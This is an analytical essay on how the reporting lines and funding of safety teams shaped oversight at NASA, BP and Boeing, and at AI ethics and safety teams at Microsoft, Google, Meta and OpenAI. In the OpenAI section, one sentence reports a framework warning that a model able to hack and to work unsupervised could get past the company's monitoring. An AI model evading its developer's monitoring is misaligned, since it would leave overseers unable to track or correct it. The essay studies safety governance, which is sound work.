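The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that shuttle managers bought safety services from the space flight centers, so a program's budget affected how much checking it received, and safety staff depended for their livelihoods on the people whose work they checked. One official held four overlapping safety roles and had to independently assess his own activities. Safety staff also lacked the means to do detailed analysis, so they could only approve the engineers' work or argue against it in meetings with people who nearly always knew more.

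During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, NASA's safety staff were largely silent. A separate team of engineers asked for images of the damaged wing, but program managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the shuttle was in danger without images that could have provided the evidence.

NASA had something like a risk register, which listed 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew. Managers had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Any company's risk register could accumulate outdated waivers in the same way if executives can accept a risk once and never have to renew the decision.

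The Columbia board also found that system safety specialists were too cut off from mainstream engineering to influence the shuttle's design. NASA's safety staff were badly placed to see hazards because they were distant from the program's technical work, and badly placed to report them because they depended on the program for funding.

The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority, a group of engineers funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would own the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, said in a report by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, which matters because normalization starts when people stop calling something a problem.

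The board's model was the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The engineers in charge of the program's technical rules are also responsible for safety, so the program doesn't need a separate watchdog to persuade them to care about it. The board also admired the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. The board reported that 2.9% of those launches failed, against 14.6% of commercial ones. The rockets and missions differed, so the checks probably explain only part of that gap.

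NASA began a new engineering center before the board had published its report. The center was soon doing independent tests and reviews (NASA, 2004). But according to Vaughan, it wasn't the authority the board had in mind, and NASA had to start work on a second organization. When shuttle flights resumed in July 2005, the fuel tank shed another large piece of foam, and NASA paused flights again to redesign the tank.

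The shuttle then flew until 2011 without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. Two of the first 113 flights had lost their crews. Even at that rate, NASA had about a two-in-three chance of completing the last 22 safely.

NASA's difficulties with dissent seem to have continued after the shuttle program ended. In February 2026 the agency placed the troubled 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in its most serious class of mishap, the same class as the Challenger and Columbia disasters, although Starliner's crew survived. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was in decision making and leadership rather than hardware (Michigan Public, 2026). The management scholar Michael Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, thought that many of the problems he had found in his research on Columbia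 had recurred.

### BP puts its own inspectors inside its operations

Before 2005, BP left much of its safety management to individual business units, so the managers responsible for output also decided how much to spend on preventing accidents. In March 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. BP then appointed a company-wide safety chief. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig still exploded in April 2010 while working on a BP well, killing 11 people and injuring 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

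BP may have weakened its safety oversight between the two accidents. In a list of questions for the company, ProPublica (2010) stated that BP's Alaska subsidiary had moved its safety oversight team down a tier and cut the team's direct line to the subsidiary's president. If this is accurate, it shows that a company can quietly remove a reporting line, but the claim comes from a journalist's question, not an investigator's finding.

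After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, set up a central unit for safety and operational risk. Its specialists worked inside refineries and exploration projects but answered to a separate safety chief, Mark Bly, who reported to Dudley. They could intervene in any of BP's technical activities, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. A BP spokesman said Bly would have a stronger role than earlier safety chiefs because he would have representatives with this authority in every business unit (Claims Journal, *BP to Restructure, Create New Safety Unit*, 2010).

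This is close to the embedded team with a separate reporting line in the earlier worked example. The unit had "operational risk" in its name, but its scope was narrower than ERM's. Its staff dealt with fires, leaks and blowouts, and didn't have to rank them against lawsuits or currency losses.

The unit was fully operational by June 2011, but it is hard to tell whether it worked. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center criticized BP for not publishing any broad analysis of the leadership and organizational failures behind the disaster. Accidents on that scale are so rare that several years without one would prove little. Better evidence would be a count of how often the unit's specialists stopped or changed work against a manager's wishes, and a record of what happened to those specialists afterwards.

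### Boeing changes its reporting lines

Boeing's engineers used to report mainly to the business units that built and sold its aircraft. Some also did certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, which lets manufacturers' employees approve designs and witness tests on its behalf. Boeing has more than 1,000 of these employees, known as unit members. Boeing pays them, but they must act independently of the company when they do this work.

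Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Later in 2019 the company announced that all its engineers would report up to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. It also created a product safety organization whose leader reported to both the chief engineer and a new board safety committee. In 2021 it separated the office that manages unit members from the design engineers and the business units.

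Congress had ordered an outside review, which appeared in February 2024 as the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. The panel held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It concluded that the restructuring had reduced, but not removed, managers' opportunities to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them. Managers could still do so through, for example, salaries and the rankings that decide whom Boeing furloughs first.

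Some engineers had changed supervisors only "on paper". They had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. Company supervisors with power over unit members' pay and careers also took part in the annual audits of those members' certification work. Some unit members who had raised concerns about interference said their managers began treating them differently, or that they got new assignments they hadn't asked for.

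The rules against interference also made some engineers reluctant to talk to unit members about compliance, because a heated conversation could look like undue pressure. The panel worried that poor communication during design was hampering the engineering. An AI developer that strictly separated its safety testers from its researchers could have the same problem.

Boeing's executives still had only a small direct financial stake in safety. The panel calculated that product safety made up about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022. Boeing had given employees a confidential reporting channel, but many doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Some of those managers could end up investigating complaints from their own staff.

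In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The panel did not investigate the incident, so we can't learn from its report whether reporting lines contributed. By September 2024 the FAA had accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

### Does structure create culture?

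In *Organising for Safety*, the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2019) thinks an organization's culture comes largely from its structure. For that reason, he thinks the training courses and campaigns that companies often run to make staff take safety more seriously seldom work. In his account, decentralized companies let profit and production take precedence over safety, and central control of risk encourages better habits.

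Safe Work Australia, the national workplace safety agency, explains that Hopkins defines culture as the way a group does things. The useful question is then why people behave as they do. A refinery engineer who reported to the refinery's manager, for example, would soon learn which objections the manager would tolerate. If she reported to a chief engineer who wasn't responsible for output, she would have less reason to hold back. After a few years her colleagues would expect engineers to object and new recruits would pick up the habit, so the culture would have changed without a workshop.

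Skeptics doubt that changing an organization's structure can improve safety that much. The Columbia board warned that culture can persist through reorganizations and changes of key personnel. Some critics of Hopkins think he has cause and effect reversed, because leaders choose structures that fit what they already value. A chief executive who wants fast launches can create a safety office, understaff it and appoint a head who won't object.

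Vaughan objects that the pressure often comes from outside. The White House and Congress gave NASA ambitious goals but too little money, so it had to keep to the schedule to survive. She describes a "culture of production" that the post-Challenger reforms left largely untouched. Warwick reports that NASA's shuttle budget and workforce fell by 40% in the 1990s, and that the cuts undid some of the safety improvements. Vaughan also warns that new structures make an organization more complicated, which can itself cause mistakes.

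### Testing the argument on the three cases

NASA created a central safety office after losing a shuttle in 1986, but the office had no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere in the agency, and the programs still funded their work. NASA had changed only the part of the structure that outsiders could see, so the loss of a second shuttle in 2003 is weaker evidence against Hopkins than it looks. BP's safety chief after Texas City seems to have been in a similar position, without representatives in the business units who could intervene.

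At Boeing the change went further, and interference became harder. Much of the remaining pressure came through pay, furloughs, daily supervision and other matters that the old managers still controlled. This supports Hopkins fairly well, if "structure" means who actually controls such matters.

This defense of him makes the theory impossible to disprove if every failed reorganization is dismissed as not a real one. A fair test has to name the important features in advance. The three cases suggest asking who funds the safety staff, who sets their pay, whether they can run their own tests, and who can waive a rule. If a developer took control of all four away from the people who build its models and objections still changed nothing, the skeptics would have a much stronger case.

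Challenger shows why the ability to run tests belongs on that list. A separate reporting line helps people who think something is wrong and are afraid to say so. At least one engineer tried hard to prevent the accident and backed off when managers opposed him. But during the earlier slide in standards, most of the experts sincerely believed the seals were safe, and safety staff who relied on their analysis would have believed it too, whoever paid them. The safety staff needed their own evidence, or a rule that forbade flying with any erosion until someone outside the program had approved it.

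The skeptics are right about outside pressure, because a technical authority can refuse a waiver but can't supply the money or time to fix the problem. NASA couldn't set its own budget. Executives at an AI developer have more say over their launch dates, but competitors and investors limit how much delay those executives will accept.

Still, structure has the practical advantage that managers know how to change it. The Columbia board gave NASA precise instructions about reporting lines and funding but only vague ones about culture. NASA responded by hiring consultants to survey its staff, 40% of whom replied. The agency asked for data on cultural change within six months, in time for its planned return to flight, and for a transformed culture within three years. Vaughan points out that this rush repeated the obsession with deadlines that NASA was trying to fix.

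### Why these cases prove less than they seem to

Investigators examined these organizations because something had gone badly wrong, so an arrangement that is common everywhere can look like a cause. Suppose safety staff depend on the people they check at 80 of 100 hazardous companies, and this has no effect on accidents. If five of the companies have a disaster, investigators should still expect to find dependent safety staff at four of them. The Columbia board did look at organizations with good records, but it picked them for their success, and they differed from NASA in much more than their reporting lines.

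Hindsight adds to the problem because, as Vaughan acknowledges, the mistakes NASA avoided after Challenger left no trace, while the one it repeated was widely studied.

The organizations also changed many things at once. BP got a new chief executive, split its exploration and production business into three parts and began a review of its bonuses, according to Offshore Engineer's *Macondo mess triggers BP shakeup*. BP also judged performance in the last quarter of 2010 solely on safety, according to a leaked memo described by the campaign group Oil Change International. If BP's managers became more careful that winter, it could have been because of their bonuses, the inspectors or the memory of the disaster. Boeing added a board committee, a reporting channel and new training, and lost many experienced engineers during the pandemic.

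A stronger study would compare similar refineries or aircraft programs within one company, some with centrally employed safety staff and some without, before any of them had an accident. It would count events that happen every month, such as waivers granted, late design changes and decisions to stop work.

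## What happened to ethics units at large technology companies?

Nobody has run that kind of comparison at a technology company. The closest substitute is a series of reorganizations at Microsoft, Google and Meta (called Facebook until 2021). The evidence about them comes from company statements, leaked recordings and employees who were often unhappy about losing their teams.

| Year | Unit | Where it was | What the company did |
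|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Facebook's Civic Integrity | A team of its own | Spread its staff among other teams |
| 2021 | Google's Ethical AI | The research division | Put it under a new executive in the same division |
| 2022 | Google's Responsible Innovation | A central review team | Moved it into the compliance office |
| 2022–23 | Microsoft's Ethics and Society | The AI organization | Transferred most staff, then abolished the team |
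| 2023 | Meta's Responsible AI | A team of its own | Moved most staff into AI product work |
| 2024 | Google's Responsible Innovation | The compliance office | Moved most staff to Trust and Safety |
| 2024 | Google's Responsible AI researchers | The research division | Moved them to Google DeepMind |
| 2025 | Meta's risk reviewers | A central risk organization | Automated many reviews and cut jobs |
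| 2026 | Google DeepMind's responsibility team | Google DeepMind | Moved it to global affairs |

When a company is reported to have disbanded its ethics team, the team's work may not have ended. Suppose the team had ten people who tested products for bias. They might run the same tests from another department. Their new managers might instead give them other tasks, which would end the testing even though all ten still had jobs. Or they might keep testing and writing up their results, but have no power to object to what product managers launch.

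Companies usually announce that staff have transferred, which is consistent with all three. A later decision in which somebody objected is better evidence.

### Microsoft moves its ethicists closer to the products

Microsoft had an Office of Responsible AI that wrote company-wide rules, and a separate Ethics and Society team that helped designers and engineers apply them. One former employee told the newsletter Platformer that people didn't know what to do with the office's principles, so the team showed them how to apply the principles and made rules where none existed. Ethics and Society was largest in 2020, with about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

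In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and transferred most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained the decision in a meeting, according to audio obtained by Platformer. He said the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused, but said that the team wasn't going away and that more of its energy would go into individual product teams. Five months later he told the remaining staff that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of 10,000 job cuts.

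The interview studies found that putting ethics staff in product teams can get them involved earlier. But the main reason Montgomery gave for doing so was that he wanted to move faster, and someone who joins a product team for that purpose will find it awkward to slow the team down.

Some of the work did move. Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. TechRadar's *Microsoft lays off team responsible for AI ethics* reports that this office kept its job of setting company-wide rules. Other work seems to have stopped. The seven people remaining after October said they were too few to carry out their plans, and one employee thought the final cut left nobody looking at the design of AI products as a whole.

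The best evidence of the team's influence is a memo it wrote in 2022 about Bing Image Creator, which turns a written description into a picture. Testers had found that a prompt naming just an artist and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to distinguish from the artist's own. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would sell an artist's work to people who searched for their name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the team's concerns.

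Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made smaller changes than the team had asked for. The team had also argued that the problem threatened Microsoft's brand, an approach that had worked for ethics staff elsewhere, but Microsoft still didn't adopt its main remedies. A separate team can therefore lose an important argument while it still exists. The team was also only partly separate, because the AI organization, whose leaders were under pressure to ship, decided to break it up.

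### Google's Ethical AI researchers

Google's Ethical AI team did research rather than approve launches. Its leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, were well known for their work on bias in AI. In December 2020, Gebru left after a dispute about a paper that criticized large language models, a technology central to Google's business. Executives had told her to retract the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said Google had fired her.

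Two weeks later a group of Google's AI researchers sent management a list of demands, including new policies and leadership changes, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to centralise AI ethics team amid anger over researcher’s exit* (2021). In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its network. The next month it put its responsible AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, describe this as an attempt to stabilize the teams. Google dismissed Mitchell the day after it announced the change, saying she had broken its rules on confidential documents.

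The research continued and sometimes changed products. Google's responsible AI researchers worked with Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, on a ten-point scale of skin tones. Most of the industry used a six-point scale with too few darker shades, which made it harder to notice when image software worked badly for people with dark skin. Google put the new scale into its phones, photo service and image search.

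That is real influence, but the skin tone scale improved Google's products, whereas Gebru's paper questioned whether one of its most important technologies was a good idea. A team can have a long record of improving products while its members avoid questioning the technology behind them. The remaining staff had seen what happened to two leaders, and putting them under a new executive in the same research division gave them no protection if they wrote a similar paper.

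### Google folds its reviews into enterprise risk management

The Responsible Innovation team was more involved in launches. It reviewed research and products against Google's AI Principles, published in 2018. In 2022 Google moved the team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) says the aim was more centralized governance across all the company's product areas. Its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports that Google was increasingly integrating its AI reviews into its enterprise risk management (ERM) frameworks. Few companies have publicly described such a literal case of folding AI review into ERM.

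Reviewers scored each risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its likelihood and frequency, before allowing for any safeguards. They counted harm to the people a product might affect, not just losses to Google. They also considered the harm of not launching. A tool that helps doctors diagnose a disease, for example, might treat some patients unfairly, but withholding it could leave others undiagnosed. This is reasonable in principle, but a product team will usually be much better at describing its product's benefits than a reviewer is at describing harms that haven't happened yet.

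The reviewers then gave what Google called launch guidance. They could approve a product, approve it with recommendations, or suggest a more thorough rework.

The fullest account of a review that held back a product concerns Imagen, Google's system for generating images from text. Reviewers worried about faked pictures of real people, and Google at first blocked Imagen from producing any people, even in internal tests. Employees complained, partly because other companies' systems had no such limit. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and showed that existing software could reliably detect realistic ones. Google relaxed the rule to allow people as long as their faces weren't photorealistic. But it decided not to release Imagen to the public, because early tests showed a bias toward lighter skin and toward Western gender stereotypes in pictures of different professions.

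This is what a safety team would want. The objection came early, the restriction was strict at first, and Google loosened it only when it had evidence. However, Google had only recently moved the team into the compliance office, so the office doesn't deserve much of the credit.

The 2023 report describes a similar discussion with a different result. Reviewers weighed the danger of faked photographs of people against the benefits for small businesses that need pictures for advertising, and agreed on an approach that would make the technology available with strict testing and filters. The filters may have improved enough to justify this, or reviewers may have become less willing to hold back something that competitors were already selling. We would need to see the test results to know which.

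Integration clearly increased the number of reviews. In 2022 product and research teams had often requested them, but by 2023 Google was reviewing all its generative AI projects and had more than doubled the total, to over 500. Unless Google also doubled its reviewers, they spent less time on each review or the product teams did more of the work. Google described its risk frameworks as a foundation for "first-line reviews". More products probably got some scrutiny, but people independent of the launch may have done a smaller share of it.

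### Google moves the reviewers again

Jen Gennai, who had founded and led Google's Responsible Innovation team, left it early in 2024, and 90% of its staff moved to Trust and Safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Trust and Safety, part of Google's global affairs division, handles misuse of the company's products. Some employees doubted that Google could still keep its promises about responsible AI.

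In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the research division's responsible AI teams would join Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, to be closer to where researchers build the models. He said that other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, where Google was investing more in testing, and that these moves would clarify who was accountable for what. He presented the changes as part of a wider effort to simplify decisions and work faster.

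Google had therefore split the work between people close to the models and people who dealt with finished products. In February 2026 it still had a vice president in each group, and the two jointly introduced its annual report on responsible AI in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026).

That August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility would move from DeepMind to global affairs in early September. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to find risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that staff worried about losing access. Two years earlier, Google had argued that responsibility staff should be closer to the models.

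The reorganization moved the team into global affairs, which fits neither of the usual kinds of integration. Global affairs doesn't build models, so its managers have less reason than DeepMind's to worry about a launch date. But it also lobbies governments and works on public policy, and an executive who is telling lawmakers that Google's models are safe may not welcome a written finding that one of them is good at hacking. The team may have exchanged one conflict of interest for another. If the staff are right about access, it will also see fewer of the hazards. It is too early to tell from a disputed release how much influence the team has kept.

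Google has also changed the rules that its reviewers apply. In 2022 and 2023, it listed four kinds of AI it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Reviewers had built a procedure for surveillance cases in which they considered the system's purpose, its users, and possible safeguards. Google dropped the list in February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, a post from that month, the company says it regularly reviews its policies and updates them when necessary.

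Reviews can continue under the new principles with the same staff and forms, but reviewers have less to rely on when they object. They can no longer point to a published prohibition and have to argue each case on its merits.

In 2026 Google signed a deal with the Pentagon for classified AI work. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned because he thought the deal lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Kanchwala reports in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that Turner had spent months urging tighter restrictions and that about 600 employees opposed the deal. Google's old list of prohibited uses might not have prevented it, since the weapons ban covered only technology whose main purpose was to injure people. But the list would have given Turner and the other opponents a written commitment to cite.

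### Alphabet's settlement with its shareholders

Alphabet, Google's parent company, also agreed in 2025 to spend $500 million over ten years on its compliance structure, after shareholders sued its leaders on the company's behalf, arguing that they were responsible for Google's alleged antitrust violations. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the board would create a separate committee for risk and compliance, which the audit committee had previously handled. A committee of senior vice presidents would deal with regulatory matters and report to Pichai.

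A judge entered the final judgment in October 2025 and kept the power to enforce the settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025), so Alphabet's leaders can't simply dissolve the new committee when it becomes inconvenient, the way Microsoft's leaders dissolved Ethics and Society.

The $500 million commitment is small for Alphabet. It comes to $50 million a year, about 1/7,000 of the company's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion. It is also a minimum, so its effect depends on how much Alphabet would have spent anyway. *Alphabet to Pour $500 Million Into Sweeping Internal Reforms* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025) reports that the shareholders said the reforms would go beyond antitrust and could set a benchmark for other large companies. But the shareholders had negotiated the deal and were asking the court to approve it, so they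 had an incentive to praise it.

For a safety team, the main benefit would be a board committee with time for risk. Suppose a tester at Google finds that a model gives users advice that breaks a privacy law. The settlement should help that finding reach the directors, because it is a compliance problem. If the tester finds that the model could help someone design a pathogen, and no law forbids releasing the model, a committee set up to prevent violations of the law has much less reason to review the finding. The directors could choose to hear about it, but a judge enforcing a compliance settlement is unlikely to make them.

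Alphabet also has to preserve communications about compliance, which the shareholders' *Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025) lists among the benefits. This should make it harder for a manager to deny having received a warning, and a manager who knows that lawyers may read an email might act on it sooner. But it may also make people more careful about what they write, and a manager might ask the tester to report by phone instead. Platformer notes that ethics teams can cause legal trouble for a company by spelling out risks that later come up in a lawsuit.

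### Two teams that Meta dispersed

Facebook's Civic Integrity team worked on election misinformation and political violence. In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, the company broke up the team and spread its staff among other groups. Frances Haugen, a former member who leaked thousands of internal documents, said this was when she stopped trusting Facebook to invest enough in preventing harm. Facebook said it had merged the team into a larger one so that its methods would benefit the whole company.

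A mob attacked the US Capitol five weeks after Facebook broke up the team, and Haugen connected the two events. The connection is hard to test because Facebook had also relaxed some of its election safeguards after the vote, and it might have done so even with the team intact.

Meta's Responsible AI team, formed in 2019, had a similar end. In November 2023 The Information reported that most of its members were moving to the group that built generative AI products, and that others would work on AI infrastructure. Meta said the team's members would continue to support responsible AI across the company. This was a move into the first line, as at Microsoft. But Business Insider had already reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before it could do anything. If so, the team had little power to object even before the reorganization.

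### Meta's risk reviewers

Meta also had a group of reviewers with real authority over launches. Its history begins with a legal order in July 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept new restrictions for 20 years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had accused the company of breaking an earlier privacy order.

The company had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launching it, and keep a record of its decisions. It also had to appoint compliance officers whom only an independent committee of the board could remove. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and could face penalties for a false statement. An outside assessor would check the privacy program every two years.

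These protections resemble the ones that bank regulators recommend for chief risk officers, and in some ways they are stronger, because the committee's control over dismissals was mandatory. Meta built a large risk organization to do the reviews. Before 2025, product changes could not go out to billions of users until risk assessors had approved them, according to an NPR story carried by WYSU (2025). That power to block changes makes Meta's organization the closest of the three companies' to a true second line, since Google's reviewers were part of a compliance office but only gave guidance.

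The reviewers' work also grew beyond what the order required, covering harm to children and the spread of misleading content as well as privacy. Equal opportunity offices in American companies had developed similarly.

Internal documents that NPR obtained described Meta's plans in 2025 to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate answer from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team would decide whether to ask for a human review. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, but the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety.

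There is a good case for automating routine reviews. A reviewer who has to check hundreds of minor changes, such as a new button color, will have less attention left for a dangerous change. But the product team now does much of the sorting between routine and risky changes. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that privacy is not the focus of their job.

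Suppose, with invented numbers, that product teams make 1,000 changes a year, 20 of them seriously harmful, and human reviewers look at all 1,000 and catch 15 of the harmful ones. Under the new system, the teams refer 100 changes to the reviewers, including 10 of the harmful ones. The reviewers now have ten times as long for each change and catch 9. To match the old total, the software has to catch 6 of the other 10. But the product teams didn't think those 10 were worth referring, and the software relies on the same teams' questionnaire answers. NASA's senior reviewers had a similar problem when they depended on the project engineers' own analysis.

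Meta then cut jobs in its risk division in October 2025. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for Meta's products, told staff that technology could now handle routine work and that the division needed fewer roles. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number of cuts at more than 100. According to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*, the cuts affected product risk program managers, among others, and Meta merged one team into a renamed regulatory compliance group. Meta had cut 600 jobs in its AI division earlier that week, so it wasn't singling out the risk staff.

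All three outcomes seem to have occurred at once. Software took over some of the reviews, the people who lost their jobs stopped doing the work, and those who remain can no longer count on seeing every important change before it launches.

### What the FTC order protected

Meta dispersed its Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams, neither of which was backed by a legal order. Its privacy review organization, which was backed by one, grew for several years under the same chief executive and the same pressure to launch products. This is good evidence that a legal order can help a risk function survive, although privacy was also backed by European law, and Meta knew from a $5 billion penalty how much a violation could cost.

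The order protected the review process much better than it protected the people who carried it out. Meta had to review its products, but it evidently concluded that software could do most of the reviewing. Meta couldn't dismiss the compliance officers without the committee's consent, but the order didn't give the same protection to the program managers below them, who were probably more likely to spot a problem in a particular product. Moore would have been in the same position at HBOS.

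The order also covered only privacy. Meta had extended its reviews to children's safety and misinformation by choice, and could cut those reviews back without breaking the order. The order would not cover a dangerous ability in an AI model unless the model also misused personal data. Even on privacy, the order left product managers' pay and promotion to Meta. NPR reported that the company still judged product teams partly on how quickly they launched, which gave them a reason to describe a project as routine when they filled in the questionnaire.

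## What happened when OpenAI moved safety work into research?

OpenAI has agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, though nothing equivalent to Meta's FTC order. The attorneys general let it restructure in October 2025 on conditions that included a safety committee with real powers. The agreements protect that committee more than the staff who would report problems to it, and OpenAI's management has repeatedly reorganized those staff.

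### Teams that ended with their leaders

Two articles from The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), give most of the dates. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.

| Team | Its work | When it ended | What happened to its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI far more capable than people | May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left |
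| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping the company's work in line with its mission | February 2026 | Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist" and later left |
| Preparedness | Tests for catastrophic risks | Disputed | Dylan Scandinaro moved to work on AI that improves itself |

In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to the Superalignment team. When Leike left less than a year later, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The promise evidently didn't give the team's leaders the influence they wanted.

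The first three teams ended when their leaders resigned or changed jobs. The leaders may have left because their teams were already losing arguments, so we can't conclude that the departures caused the closures. Either way, OpenAI didn't treat the leaders' jobs as posts it had to fill, whereas a large American bank must have a chief risk officer.

The job of head of safety systems has lasted longer. Lilian Weng held it before Johannes Heidecke, who took over in 2024. When Heidecke left in July 2026, OpenAI named Saachi Jain interim head and began looking for a permanent one. Heidecke's staff trained models to behave well and tested them for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI needs both kinds of work to release a model. Because a team that helps release products is harder to do without than one that thinks about the distant future, it is more likely to survive, though not necessarily more able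 to object.

### The July 2026 merger

Heidecke left as OpenAI was moving its safety teams into research, under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted safety work to have an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Critics replied that the teams would be less independent and have less leverage to delay or block a product.

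Chen's argument is about seeing hazards early, while the critics' is about getting executives to act on them. If Chen is right, we should now see OpenAI change more training runs partway through, before anyone has announced a launch date. The critics could be right at the same time, in which case we should also see OpenAI delay fewer launches that research executives want to go ahead.

The merger is a poor test of how reporting lines affect safety teams, though. According to The Next Web, it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead, so the staff weren't moving from full independence to none. Several senior safety people also left around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. If safety staff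 lose influence in the next year, these departures could be as much to blame as the new reporting line.

The NASA, BP and Boeing cases raise four questions about any such move: who funds the safety staff, who sets their pay, whether they can run their own tests, and who can waive a rule. OpenAI's safety staff can run their own tests, but a research executive now heads their reporting line, and the power to waive a rule belongs to people above that executive.

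### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and gave responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web on August 18, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

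Nobody disputes that different people now lead work on different risks, and that Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, has moved to a narrower job. People disagree about whether what remains counts as a team.

The answer matters because someone has to combine the findings. The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, assigned the Preparedness team to test the limits of models and combine the results into reports. If a model is fairly good at hacking and fairly good at working for days without supervision, neither result might alarm the specialist who measured it. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, warns that a model with both abilities could get past the company's monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to track.

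In OpenAI's account, all the specialists report to Jain, so she can spot such combinations. The Financial Times's account implies that the job may instead fall to a committee that sees only what the specialists send it.

There is still a case for splitting up the work. The Next Web points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, and that its members may not know the models best. Ethics staff at other companies had that trouble when they had no product of their own. Specialists who work beside the engineers will probably catch more problems within their own subjects but fewer that fall between them.

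### Who can overrule a safety objection?

If one of OpenAI's cybersecurity specialists finds that a new model can break into well-defended systems without human help and wants to delay its release, she can take the finding to Jain, who can take it to Glaese. The finding also goes to the Safety Advisory Group, leaders from different parts of the company who run the Preparedness Framework. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

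| Who | What they can do about a release | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff and their head | Run tests and report the results | Research and company executives |
| Safety Advisory Group | Decide whether a threshold has been crossed and recommend safeguards | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI's leadership | Approve or reject the recommendation | The Safety and Security Committee |
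| Safety and Security Committee | Require safeguards or stop the release | Nobody in management |

The 2025 framework gave the committee only "oversight". The committee gained the power to stop a release in the restructuring that October, when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a social purpose alongside profit. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company. According to the advocacy campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), which opposed the restructuring, the committee has an effective right of approval over safety and security decisions. When making those decisions, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

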